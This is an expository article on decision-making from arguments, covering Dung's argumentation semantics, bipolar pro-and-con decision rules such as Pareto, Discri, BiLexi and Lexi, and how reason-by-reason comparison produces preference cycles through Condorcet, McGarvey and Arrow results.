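# Preferences derived from arguments: transitivity, completeness and exploitability

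## What it means to derive a preference from arguments

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and should choose, usually starts from a preference relation, which records which options an agent finds at least as good as which others. Textbooks mostly take this relation as given, but many agents do not have one when a choice comes up. They collect reasons for and against each option, judge which of those reasons hold up, and only then rank the options. A ranking reached this way is a preference derived from arguments. *Using arguments for making decisions* (Prade, 2012) traces the advice to decide by pros and cons back to Benjamin Franklin. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since given the practice a mathematical form. This lets them ask whether rankings built from reasons have the properties that decision theorists normally assume, such as never placing A above B, B above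 C, and C above A. They can also ask what can happen to an agent whose rankings lack these properties.

### A choice between two flats

A tenant has to choose between two flats. The flat on the hill is ten minutes' walk from work. The flat by the river is forty minutes away, but its rent is £100 a month lower. There is one reason for each. Then a friend points out that the river flat's rent leaves out heating, which comes to about £100 a month. This removes the reason for the river flat by undermining the belief that it saves money, but it doesn't add a reason for the hill flat. If the landlord then writes that the new lease includes heating, the friend's objection no longer holds, and the saving is again a reason to choose the river flat.

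The arguments about the short walk and the low rent support options, while those about heating and the lease concern facts. Amgoud and Vesic (2009), in *On Revising Argumentation-Based Decision Systems*, call the first kind practical and the second epistemic.

### Argumentation frameworks

The usual formal tool for such exchanges is the argumentation framework, which Dung introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. Only an argument's place in the graph of attacks matters, not its content.

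A semantics is a rule that picks out the sets of arguments an agent may accept together, and each set that it picks out is an extension. Dung built his semantics from three notions:

- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every member of S is acceptable with respect to S.

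A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. In a finite framework, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, reaches the grounded extension after finitely many steps. Dung associates the grounded extension with a sceptical reasoner and preferred extensions with a credulous one.

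In the flats example, let s be the saving on rent, h the missing heating and l the new lease, so that l attacks h and h attacks s. Nothing attacks l, so F(∅) = {l}. Since l attacks the only attacker of s, F({l}) = {l, s}. Applying F again changes nothing, so {l, s} is the grounded extension. It is also the only preferred extension, because the admissible sets are ∅, {l} and {l, s}, and the last contains the other two. It is stable too, since l attacks h, the only argument outside it.

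Dung uses a stock example, the Nixon diamond, in which two arguments attack each other. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist (argument a), but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was (argument b). Each argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {a} and {b} are both admissible, because each argument attacks its own attacker. These are the two preferred extensions, and both are stable.

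Suppose three arguments form a cycle in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Any two of them conflict, so an admissible set can contain at most one. But {a} is not admissible, because c attacks a and a does not attack c, and {b} and {c} fail for the same reason. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, which makes it both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension. There is no stable extension, because the empty set attacks nothing and each single argument attacks only one of the other two.

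| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: l attacks h, h attacks s | {l, s} | {l, s} | {l, s} |
| Mutual attack: a and b | ∅ | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |
| Ring: a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | ∅ | ∅ | none |

Dung argued that a framework without a stable extension need not contain a mistake. His example was a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next. The three possible couples attack one another in a ring, and no arrangement of them is stable. The framework has no stable extension because it represents this situation correctly.

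Dung also proved that the agreement in the first row of the table holds for any framework with no endless sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before it. Such a framework has exactly one extension under all three semantics. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when its attacks form no loops. The semantics can also agree when there is a loop. In Dung's opening example, citizens of two warring countries blame each other's government for blocking negotiations, and their arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds an argument that attacks the other's reply and that nobody answers. The loop remains, but the first speaker's two arguments stand under all three semantics.

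### From accepted arguments to a ranking

An agent that has accepted a set of arguments still needs a way to rank its options by them. Amgoud and Prade (2009) proposed a general two-step scheme for this in *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*. The agent first evaluates all its arguments, about both facts and options, with one of Dung's semantics. It then compares the options in pairs by the arguments that survived, using a rule that may count only pros, only cons, or both.

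Amgoud and Vesic describe a simple version in enough detail to compute by hand. Practical arguments for different options attack each other, and such an attack succeeds unless its target is at least as strong as the attacker. Epistemic arguments may attack practical ones, but never the reverse, which prevents wishful thinking. For example, the fact that a cheap flat would be pleasant to have is no evidence that the rent includes heating. *A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) contains a matching result for an earlier framework, in which adding arguments about options does not change the agent's conclusions about facts.

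Each option then receives one of four statuses. It is acceptable if at least one argument for it belongs to every extension. It is negotiable if it is not acceptable but at least one argument for it belongs to some extension. It is rejected if there are arguments for it but none belongs to any extension, and non-supported if there are no arguments for it. From best to worst, the statuses rank as acceptable, negotiable, non-supported and rejected.

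The worked example has three options. The first has one argument in its favour, the second has two, and the third has none. The strongest of the three practical arguments supports the second option, but an accepted argument about the facts defeats that argument. The argument for the first option then defeats the second option's remaining, weaker argument. So the first option is acceptable, the second is rejected, and the third, which has no arguments for or against it, ranks between them.

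That last placement is debatable, and it makes the outcome depend on the choice of semantics even when the reasons and attacks are the same. Suppose the tenant cannot say whether the short walk or the low rent is the stronger reason, and a third flat has nothing in its favour. The arguments from walk and rent then attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond. Under preferred semantics, each belongs to one of the two extensions, so the hill flat and the river flat are both negotiable and rank above the third flat. Under grounded semantics, neither argument is accepted, so both flats count as rejected and the third flat ranks first.

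### The vocabulary of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) presents weak preference as the basic relation of preference logic. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the agent, as when the tenant thinks the hill flat is no worse than the river flat. The other relations follow from it.

- Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. The tenant would be sorry to get the river flat instead.
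- Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Two identical flats on the same landing are an example.
- Incomparability holds when neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say which they prefer, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

In both indifference and incomparability, the agent has no strict preference, but adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish them. A tenant who is indifferent between two identical flats will take whichever comes with £10 off the rent. Someone who cannot compare saving the pyramids with saving the panda will usually still have no preference if saving the pyramids also saves one more statue.

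Four properties describe how such comparisons fit together:

- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A tenant who ranks flats by rent alone satisfies it, because "no dearer than" carries over from pair to pair.
- Quasi-transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, though indifference need not carry over. Take a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, and a drinker who dislikes sugar. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbours but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.
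- A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic with three contracts on offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, each time for the prestige, but the third to the first, because it pays so much more.
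- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The tenant who ranks by rent alone has complete preferences; the person with the pyramids and the panda does not.

Quasi-transitivity already rules out cycles. Completeness is a separate matter, and a ranking with gaps in it can be perfectly transitive.

### Choices from menus

An observer sees an agent's choices but not its preferences, so economists also describe agents by a choice function, which assigns to every menu B a non-empty set C(B) of the options in B that the agent might choose. Given a preference relation, the obvious candidate for C(B) is the set of options in B that are at least as good as everything else in B. If the relation is complete and transitive, every finite menu contains such an option. The menu of all three contracts contains no such option for the academic, because for each contract there is another that the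 academic prefers.

The main consistency condition on choice functions is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose x and y are both on some menu and x is among the options chosen. Then on any other menu that contains both, if y is among the chosen options, x must be too. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2017), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, illustrate the axiom with a cleaning robot choosing which box to move. If the robot picks only box 1 from a menu of boxes 1 and 2, adding box 3 must not lead it to pick box 2. It may stay with box 1 or switch to box 3. Choices based on complete and transitive preferences always satisfy the axiom.

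Ferretti and colleagues used the robot to prove that choices based on arguments can meet the standard conditions for rational choice. Their robot judges boxes by three criteria, in strict order of priority: closeness to itself, closeness to the store, and small size. Whenever two boxes differ on a criterion, the difference generates an argument that one is better, and when arguments conflict, the one from the higher criterion wins. Box 1 is nearest to the robot and box 2 is nearest to the store, so the robot takes box 1. If the first two criteria are swapped, it takes box 2. They show that for any strict ranking of the criteria, the resulting preferences are complete and transitive and the choices satisfy the weak axiom.

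The proof requires that ties on a criterion carry over, so that if x ties with y on distance and y ties with z, x also ties with z. The academic's preferences also come from two ranked criteria, salary first and prestige second, but ties on salary don't carry over because a gap of $500 is too small to count and a gap of $1,000 is not. The two criteria together therefore produce a cycle, even though neither does on its own.

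### Where argument-based rankings depart from the standard model

In the standard model, preferences are complete and transitive, and choices obey the weak axiom. A ranking built from arguments can instead be cyclic. Typically, as in the academic's case, different reasons decide different pairs. No single comparison looks unreasonable, and the cycle is visible only when someone looks at all three together.

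A preference derived from arguments can also have gaps. When the arguments for two options attack each other and neither is stronger, the sceptical reading accepts neither, which may leave the agent with no accepted arguments to compare. Whether the ranking then has a gap depends on the second step. Amgoud and Vesic's scheme gives two such options the same status and so ranks them as tied, when they might otherwise have been incomparable.

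The remaining departure is dependence on context, where the ranking of two options shifts with what else is in view. Such a shift can be harmless. The tenant who learns about the heating has new information about one of the flats, so a change of mind is not inconsistent. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) gives a case that is harder to excuse. An agent has two arguments, a and b, and a attacks b, so it accepts {a}. This reveals that it prefers accepting {a} to accepting nothing. A second agent then suggests an argument c, which attacks a and is attacked by b. This is the ring of three, and under many semantics the agent now accepts nothing, although {a} is still available, the relation between a and b is unchanged, and the agent does not accept c either. If the options are sets of arguments, this violates the weak axiom.

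People do something similar in shops. Kampik and Nieves cite a field study of two brands of baked beans in a grocery store, where the cheaper brand had 19% of sales. The store then added a smaller can of the cheaper brand at the same price as the ordinary can. Almost nobody bought the small can, but the ordinary can's share rose to 33%.

The best-known reason to worry about such departures is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss. In Gustafsson's story, the dean charges the academic $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

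## Rules for weighing pros and cons, and the orderings they produce

Two people who agree on every pro and con, and on the strength of each, can still rank the options in opposite orders if they use different rules to weigh them. Whether the ranking is complete and transitive also depends on the rule.

Amgoud and Prade, in *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, classified these rules as unipolar, bipolar or non-polar. A unipolar rule uses only the arguments for each option or only those against it, while a bipolar rule uses both. A non-polar rule, as Ferretti and colleagues describe it, merges the arguments about each option into one "meta-argument" and then compares the merged arguments.

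*On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) uses the example of Luc, who is choosing between two holidays. He can sort his reasons into strong and weak ones, but he can't put numbers on them.

| | Strong pros | Weak pros | Strong cons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic holiday | landscape | none | high price, airline's terrible reputation |
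| Resort holiday | none | tennis court, pool, disco | undemocratic government |

Even unipolar rules disagree about this case. If Luc considers only pros, the scenic holiday wins if he compares the strongest pro on each side, and the resort wins if he counts them. If he considers only cons, the two tie on the strongest con, and the resort wins because it has fewer cons.

### Measuring a group of arguments

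Dubois and colleagues studied bipolar rules for agents like Luc. For an option A, let A⁺ be the set of its pros and A⁻ the set of its cons. Each argument x has a level of importance π(x). Pros and cons share one scale, so a strong argument on either side can outweigh a weak one on the other. A feature with a good and a bad side, such as eating chocolate, goes in both sets.

The scale is ordinal, which means that it records which arguments matter more but not by how much. Dubois and colleagues also assume that each step on it is large, so that weak arguments are negligible next to a strong one. A group of arguments is then exactly as important as its most important member:

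OM(A) = the highest π(x) among the arguments x in A

OM stands for "order of magnitude" and is zero for an empty set. The scenic holiday's best pro is strong, while the resort's is weak. Both have a strong worst con.

### The Pareto rule

The simplest bipolar rule compares pros with pros and cons with cons:

A ≽ B if and only if OM(A⁺) ≥ OM(B⁺) and OM(A⁻) ≤ OM(B⁻)

Luc prefers the scenic holiday because its strongest pro is stronger than the other holiday's, and their strongest cons are equally strong. The second strong con against the scenic holiday makes no difference.

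The Pareto ranking is transitive because both of its inequalities are transitive. It is incomplete because one option can be ahead on pros and behind on cons, which happens too easily. Dubois and colleagues give the example of Lucy, who can spend the summer at home or at her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where she would have to put up with a mildly annoying sister-in-law. Staying at home has no pros or cons. The estate is better on pros and worse on cons, so the rule cannot rank the two, although most people in Lucy's position would choose the estate without hesitation.

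The rule can also make a choice depend on a trivial argument. In another of their examples, Luka is choosing between two very expensive gyms. One has a squash court, which he might never use, and an inconvenient location, which matters more to him. The price is the worst con of both gyms, so the cons tie, the location is ignored, and the rule favours the gym with the squash court.

### The bipolar possibility rule

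Both problems come from never comparing a pro with a con. The bipolar possibility rule does so by treating an argument against one option as an argument for the other:

A ≽ B if and only if OM(A⁺ ∪ B⁻) ≥ OM(B⁺ ∪ A⁻)

Lucy now goes to the Riviera, since the estate is a stronger argument than the sister-in-law. For Luc, the landscape and the resort's government favour the scenic holiday, while the price and the airline favour the resort. All four arguments are strong, so the two holidays tie.

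The rule is complete, because any two levels on the scale can be compared. Its strict preferences are also transitive. Write a⁺ for OM(A⁺), a⁻ for OM(A⁻), and so on, and suppose that A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then:

max(a⁺, b⁻) > max(a⁻, b⁺) and max(b⁺, c⁻) > max(b⁻, c⁺)

Taking the larger of the two left-hand sides and the larger of the two right-hand sides gives:

max(a⁺, b⁻, b⁺, c⁻) > max(a⁻, b⁺, b⁻, c⁺)

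Both b⁺ and b⁻ appear on the right, so neither can be the largest term on the left. The largest must be a⁺ or c⁻, so max(a⁺, c⁻) > max(a⁻, c⁺), which means A ≻ C. The rule is therefore quasi-transitive and cannot produce a cycle.

Indifference is not transitive. Dubois and colleagues give the counterexample of an option B whose best pro and worst con are both at the top of the scale. Both sides of the comparison then equal the top level, whatever the other option is, so B ties with every other option.

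Suppose Luc can stay at home, which has no pros or cons, or go to a campsite whose only attraction is a pool, a weak pro. He can also take a mountain trip, with a magnificent landscape as a strong pro and a ruinous price as a strong con. The mountain trip ties with both home and the campsite, but the campsite beats home because a weak pro is better than none.

These ties look more like incomparability than indifference, because the campsite is slightly better than home but still doesn't beat the mountain trip. Dubois and colleagues concede that one would expect incomparability in some cases where the rule gives a tie, and they call this the most debatable part of the rule.

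The ties also affect choices from menus. If the menu contains only home and the mountain trip, Luc may choose either. If the campsite is added, he may choose the campsite or the mountain trip, but not home. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that home remain a permissible choice if the mountain trip does, since he could choose either from the smaller menu. Home is excluded because it loses to the campsite, even though both home and the campsite tie with the mountain trip.

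Decision analysts sometimes repair a ranking that is not transitive. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias, in *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, mention transitive closure, which adds A ≽ C wherever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Here the repair would do harm, because it would remove Luc's one strict preference. Home is at least as good as the mountain trip, which is at least as good as the campsite, so the closure makes home at least as good as the campsite, and all three options tie.

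### The implicative rule

Another way to restore transitivity is to treat such conflicts as gaps in the ranking. Let δ be the highest level of importance found among all the arguments about A and B. Under the implicative rule, A ≽ B if and only if two conditions hold:

- if B has a pro at level δ, so does A;
- if A has a con at level δ, so does B.

For Luc, δ is the strong level. Both holidays have a strong con, but only the scenic holiday has a strong pro, so he prefers it. The Pareto rule gives the same preference for Luc, but the two rules disagree about Lucy, who chooses the Riviera under the implicative rule.

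Dubois and colleagues proved that the implicative rule is transitive and keeps every strict preference of the bipolar possibility rule. But it is incomplete, because two options are incomparable when one has both a pro and a con at the highest level and the other has nothing at that level. Their example compares a dangerous journey to an exceptional and mysterious part of a tropical forest with staying at home. Luc's mountain trip has the same structure. Under the implicative rule, the trip is incomparable with both home and the campsite, while the campsite still beats home, so transitivity no longer fails.

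### Why purely ordinal rules miss small differences

None of these three rules looks past the most important arguments of each kind. Under the bipolar possibility rule and the implicative rule, a very expensive hotel with a pool therefore ties with an equally expensive hotel without one. Under the Pareto rule the pool would decide, but not if both hotels also had a magnificent view. Dubois and colleagues call this the drowning effect. To avoid it, a rule should meet two further conditions:

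- Efficiency: adding a pro that matters to the agent makes an option strictly better, and adding such a con makes it strictly worse.
- Preferential independence: arguments that two options share make no difference to how they rank.

These conditions conflict with two principles that express what it means to reason only by orders of magnitude. For pros, negligibility requires that if a group of arguments A beats groups B and C separately, it also beats them combined. Closeness requires that a group keeps the same rank when arguments are added to it, if the added arguments are together no better than the group. The bipolar possibility rule satisfies general versions of both principles that cover pros and cons. Dubois and colleagues proved that, given some basic consistency conditions, it is the only complete rule that does.

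They also state that a complete or transitive rule cannot satisfy efficiency, preferential independence and the ordinal principles together unless all arguments differ in importance. This conflict arises even when there are no cons.

Closeness conflicts directly with efficiency, because adding a weak pro to an option improves it under efficiency but leaves its ranking unchanged under closeness. Giving up closeness is not enough to keep a transitive rule. Suppose the resort adds a sauna and Luc cares equally about the sauna, tennis court, pool and disco.

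1. By efficiency, tennis and disco together beat tennis alone.
2. Tennis alone ties with the pool alone, so by transitivity tennis and disco beat the pool. For the same reason they beat the sauna.
3. By negligibility, tennis and disco beat the pool and sauna combined.
4. The four attractions are interchangeable, so the same steps show that the pool and sauna beat tennis and disco. This is a contradiction.

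The second step needs two arguments of equal importance. If no two arguments are equally important, Luc can cross out the arguments the options share and rank the options by the most important argument left. This gives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies efficiency and preferential independence. It also satisfies negligibility, as long as that principle covers only comparisons between groups with no arguments in common.

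### Cancelling and counting

No rule has every desirable property when some arguments are equally important. Dubois and colleagues propose three refinements of the bipolar possibility rule. All three keep its strict preferences, break some of its ties and satisfy preferential independence.

The first, Discri, cancels the arguments that the two options share and then applies the bipolar possibility rule to the rest:

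A ≽ B if and only if A∖B is at least as good as B∖A under the bipolar possibility rule

Here A∖B contains the arguments that apply to A but not to B. The price applies to both gyms, so Luka cancels it. That leaves a medium con and a weak pro for the gym with the squash court and no arguments for or against the other gym, so he picks the other gym. Luc's holidays share no arguments, so nothing cancels and they still tie.

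Discri is complete and quasi-transitive, and it avoids the contradiction because its indifference is not transitive. Tennis alone ties with the pool, and the pool ties with tennis and disco together. But when Luc compares tennis and disco with tennis alone, the tennis court cancels out because both options include it, so the disco determines his preference.

The second refinement, BiLexi, also counts. Let δ* be the highest level at which A and B differ in their number of pros or their number of cons. Then, writing |A⁺| and |A⁻| for the numbers of A's pros and cons at level δ*:

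A ≽ B if and only if |A⁺| ≥ |B⁺| and |A⁻| ≤ |B⁻|

If there is no such level, the options tie. The method counts arguments but still treats their importance as ordinal, because one argument only cancels another of the same importance on the same side.

At the strong level, the scenic holiday has one pro and two cons, while the resort has no pros and one con. The scenic holiday has more of both, so BiLexi leaves Luc's two holidays incomparable. BiLexi is transitive but incomplete, and it fails to rank two options exactly when one has both more pros and more cons than the other at the deciding level.

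Lexi, the third refinement, allows a pro to cancel an equally important con of the same option. At each level λ, Luc subtracts the number of cons from the number of pros:

n_λ(A) = |A⁺_λ| − |A⁻_λ|

He then compares the two options' totals level by level, starting from the highest, and prefers the option with the larger total at the first level where they differ. If the totals never differ, the options tie. At the strong level, the scenic holiday has 1 − 2 = −1 and the resort has 0 − 1 = −1. At the weak level, the scenic holiday has 0 and the resort has 3, so Luc chooses the resort.

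| Rule | Complete? | Transitive? | Lucy | Luka | Luc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | no | yes | incomparable | gym with squash court | scenic |
| Bipolar possibility | yes | strict preference only | Riviera | tie | tie |
| Implicative | no | yes | Riviera | tie | scenic |
| Discri | yes | strict preference only | Riviera | better-located gym | tie |
| BiLexi | no | yes | Riviera | better-located gym | incomparable |
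| Lexi | yes | yes | Riviera | better-located gym | resort |

Lexi is complete and transitive, so it cannot satisfy negligibility among equally important arguments. Two weak pros beat one weak pro but tie with two other weak pros. Dubois and colleagues proved that Lexi is the only rule that refines the bipolar possibility rule, is complete and transitive, satisfies preferential independence, and leaves the ranking of single arguments unchanged.

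This is a strong case for Lexi if one wants all those properties, but its verdict on Luc's choice depends heavily on how he ranks the landscape. The choice between an undemocratic region and an expensive trip with a disreputable airline depends on three minor attractions only because the landscape is at the same level as the strong cons. If Luc moved the landscape one level higher, the scenic holiday would win, however many tennis courts and pools the resort had.

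### Why some rules give a complete and transitive ranking

Lexi ranks options completely and transitively because it amounts to giving each one a numerical score, and numbers are completely and transitively ordered. Luc has seven arguments on his list. If each weak argument is worth one point and each strong argument seven, the scenic holiday scores 7 − 14 = −7 and the resort scores 3 − 7 = −4. Dubois and colleagues proved that suitable weights always exist. Weights are suitable as long as an argument at one level outweighs everything that could be left to decide at lower levels. Lexi is therefore a special case of cumulative prospect theory, a numerical model of choice by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in which people subtract the weight of the cons from the weight of the pros.

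The Pareto rule in effect gives each option two scores, one for pros and one for cons, and leaves two options unranked when one scores better on pros and the other on cons. The bipolar possibility rule pools the pros of each option with the cons of the other before comparing them, so it gives no separate scores, and an option's standing depends on which option it is compared with.

Amgoud and Vesic's four statuses work like a coarse score, so they produce a complete and transitive ranking without numbers, but with many ties. Under grounded semantics no option is ever negotiable, which leaves at most three ranks.

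Ferretti and colleagues draw a similar distinction between methods that evaluate each option as a whole and methods that combine comparisons between pairs. They place Amgoud and Prade's framework in the first group and their own in the second. Pairwise methods need a separate proof of transitivity, and those that prefer one option to another when most reasons favor it can produce cycles.

Dubois and colleagues also tested their rules on people. Lexi correctly predicted nearly 80% of 2,000 decisions, and every participant agreed with it more often than with any other rule. People seldom went against a strict preference of the bipolar possibility rule. They sometimes found two options incomparable, usually options that BiLexi also treats as incomparable, so BiLexi identified these cases better than Lexi did.

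All six rules take the lists of pros and cons as given. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) point out that the rules leave out uncertainty. Luc may only suspect that the airline is as bad as its reputation, but the rules give him no way to count this as less than a full con. *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules* addresses a related limitation, that every argument applies either fully or not at all, and outlines an extension to arguments that apply to a degree.

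### A strict order of criteria

The incompatibility result has an exception when all arguments differ in importance. This is close to the setting in which Ferretti and colleagues proved that argument-based preferences can be complete and transitive. Their box-moving robot ranks its criteria strictly, with closeness to itself above closeness to the store.

Each comparison on a criterion supports two arguments. If box 1 is nearer to the robot than box 2, there is an argument that box 1 is better and an argument that box 2 is not better. Three boxes and three criteria give 42 possible arguments, including those for boxes with identical attributes. The positions and sizes of the boxes activate 16 of them. The only conflicts are between arguments about boxes 1 and 2, which the two distance criteria rank in opposite orders.

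In effect, the robot goes down its list of criteria until it reaches one that favors one box over the other. Psychologists call this Take the Best, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced it in 1996 as a fast method that needs little information. Dubois and colleagues note that Discri and Lexi both reduce to Take the Best when all arguments differ in importance. The two rules give different results for Luc's holidays only because some of the arguments are equally important.

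The robot's ranking is complete because the highest-ranked criterion on which two boxes differ decides between them, and boxes that differ on no criterion tie. The ranking is also transitive. Suppose box x beats box y on closeness to the robot, and y beats box z on closeness to the store. Since closeness to the store decided the second comparison, y and z must be equally close to the robot. So x is also closer to the robot than z, and x beats z. In general, x beats z on the higher-ranked of the two criteria that decided the other comparisons.

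The weak axiom follows. If the robot may choose x from a menu that includes y, then x is at least as good as y. If it may choose y from a second menu that includes x, then y is at least as good as everything on that menu, and by transitivity x is too. This last step fails under the bipolar possibility rule, which is why adding the campsite could remove home from Luc's choices while the mountain trip stayed.

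A strict order of criteria provides this guarantee but excludes compensation, since no number of lower criteria can outweigh a higher one. In another of Ferretti and colleagues' examples, boxes 4 and 5 are identical, and both are smaller than box 6 and nearer to the store. Box 6 is nearer to the robot. If closeness to the robot ranks first, the robot takes box 6, even if box 6 is only slightly nearer to it and the other boxes are much smaller and much nearer to the store.

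The model also requires the agent to know its options and its preferences over them before it decides. Ferretti and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out options and preferences that emerge during deliberation, and they accept the restriction because they want the guarantees of classical decision theory. The agent's choice can still change when the facts do, but its criteria and their order stay fixed. For example, if someone moves box 5 next to the robot, the robot will choose that box.

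Most importantly for someone like Luc, no two criteria may have equal priority. He considers the landscape, the price, the airline and the government equally important, and a strict order would force him to rank them. If the robot's two distance criteria had equal priority, neither of the conflicting arguments about boxes 1 and 2 would take precedence, and the proof of completeness would fail because it needs one of them to do so. Deciding by a majority of equally important criteria would settle more of these conflicts, but with three or more criteria, the majority can favour x over y, y over z, and z over x.

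## How comparing options reason by reason produces cycles

An accountant has three job offers. She cares equally about salary, commute and how interesting the work is, so she compares the offers two at a time and prefers the one that is better on more of these counts.

| Offer | Salary | Commute | Interest (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £60,000 | 50 minutes | 6 |
| Hospital | £50,000 | 10 minutes | 5 |
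| Theatre | £40,000 | 25 minutes | 9 |

Suppose someone compares job offers from a bank, a hospital and a theatre two at a time, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of salary, interest and commute. The bank beats the hospital on salary and interest, the hospital beats the theatre on salary and commute, and the theatre beats the bank on commute and interest. Her preferences form a cycle, although the ranking of the offers on each reason alone is complete and transitive.

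Gustafsson's academic also had cyclic preferences, but those depended on a salary gap too small to count. Here every difference counts, and the same three reasons bear on every comparison. The cycle comes from aggregation, the step that combines several rankings into one.

### Condorcet's paradox with reasons as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in elections in 1785. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, give the smallest case. One voter ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and a third ranks c above a above b. Majorities of two to one then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The accountant's problem is the same, with salary, commute and interest as the voters and the three offers as the candidates. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008), in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*,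 note that one can usually move between the two subjects by swapping "voter" and "criterion", but warn against doing so mechanically.

With three reasons and three options, such cycles are fairly rare. If no reason produces ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a cycle. The risk grows with the number of reasons and options. Bouyssou and colleagues cite a calculation that with 25 voters and 11 candidates, the chance that no candidate beats all the others is about one half. The calculation assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is seldom true of real reasons, so it is only a rough guide to how often an agent's preferences will form a cycle.

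An agent with cyclic preferences can still choose by comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the next, but the result depends on the order. The accountant ends up with whichever of the three offers she leaves until last. If she starts with the bank and the hospital, the bank wins and then loses to the theatre. If she starts with the bank and the theatre, the theatre wins and then loses to the hospital.

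With a fourth offer, she can end up with a job that is worse in every respect than one she turned down. Suppose a clinic offers her £48,000 and a 15-minute commute, for work that she rates at 4 out of 10. The hospital is better on all three counts. She compares the hospital with the bank and keeps the bank, then compares the bank with the theatre and keeps the theatre. The clinic beats the theatre on salary and commute, so she takes the clinic. At every step, a majority of her reasons favoured the offer she kept. This follows an example that Bouyssou and colleagues give for voting on amendments in sequence.

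### Any pattern of wins is possible

McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority comparison can produce any pattern of pairwise wins whatsoever. Bouyssou, in *Outranking relations*, restates the construction with criteria in place of voters. To make the bank beat the hospital, for example, take two reasons that rank the four offers as follows:

1. bank, hospital, theatre, clinic
2. clinic, theatre, bank, hospital

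Both rankings place the bank above the hospital. They disagree on every other pair, so they cancel out there. Adding two such reasons for each pair of options, with the intended winner in the bank's position, produces the whole pattern. This takes n(n − 1) reasons for n options, or twelve for the four offers.

So counting reasons does not, by itself, constrain an agent's pairwise preferences at all. An agent might choose in cycles, as people sometimes do in experiments, even if each of its reasons ranks all the options consistently.

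McGarvey's theorem allows as many reasons as the pattern needs, but a real agent may have only a handful. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) studied which patterns a small number of voters, here standing for reasons, can produce. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve, which Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed by checking all of the roughly 900 million patterns on eleven options, together with every way of adding a twelfth. They also found patterns on 22 options that no five voters can produce, so the largest number of options for which five voters can produce every pattern is between 12 and 21.

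The patterns that five voters cannot produce are extremely balanced. In one of them, on 23 options, each option beats exactly eleven others, and the number of options that both members of a pair beat is the same for every pair. Few agents will ever face such a menu. On an ordinary menu, having only five reasons does not protect an agent from cycles.

### Arrow's theorem applied to reasons

Counting is only one way to combine rankings, and another rule might avoid cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any such rule has a cost. Suppose that each reason ranks the options, possibly with ties, and that a rule turns these rankings into an overall preference. Arrow's conditions, translated into terms of reasons, are these:

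- Universality: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that the reasons could produce.
- Transitivity: the overall preference is always complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: if every reason favours A over B, the agent prefers A to B.
- Independence: the overall ranking of A and B depends only on how each reason ranks A and B. Other options make no difference, and neither does the size of the gap between A and B.
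- Non-dictatorship: there is no single reason that prevails whenever it favours one option over another.

With at least three options and at least two reasons, no rule meets all five. Counting meets every condition except transitivity.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove the stronger result that any rule that keeps the other four conditions will, for some combination of rankings, produce a cycle through all the options. This is worse than a cycle among three of them, which might leave another option that beats all the rest.

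Relaxing transitivity a little doesn't help much. If only strict preferences have to be transitive, Arrow's other conditions lead to what Bouyssou and colleagues call an oligarchy, a group of reasons that settles every comparison on which its members agree, while each member can block any strict preference that goes against it. In their example, two reasons have a weight of 0.4 each and four have a weight of 0.05 each, and an option wins only if the reasons in its favour add up to more than 0.7. When the two heavy reasons favour different options, the options tie, whatever the other four favour. An oligarchy with one member is a dictator, and larger oligarchies produce more ties.

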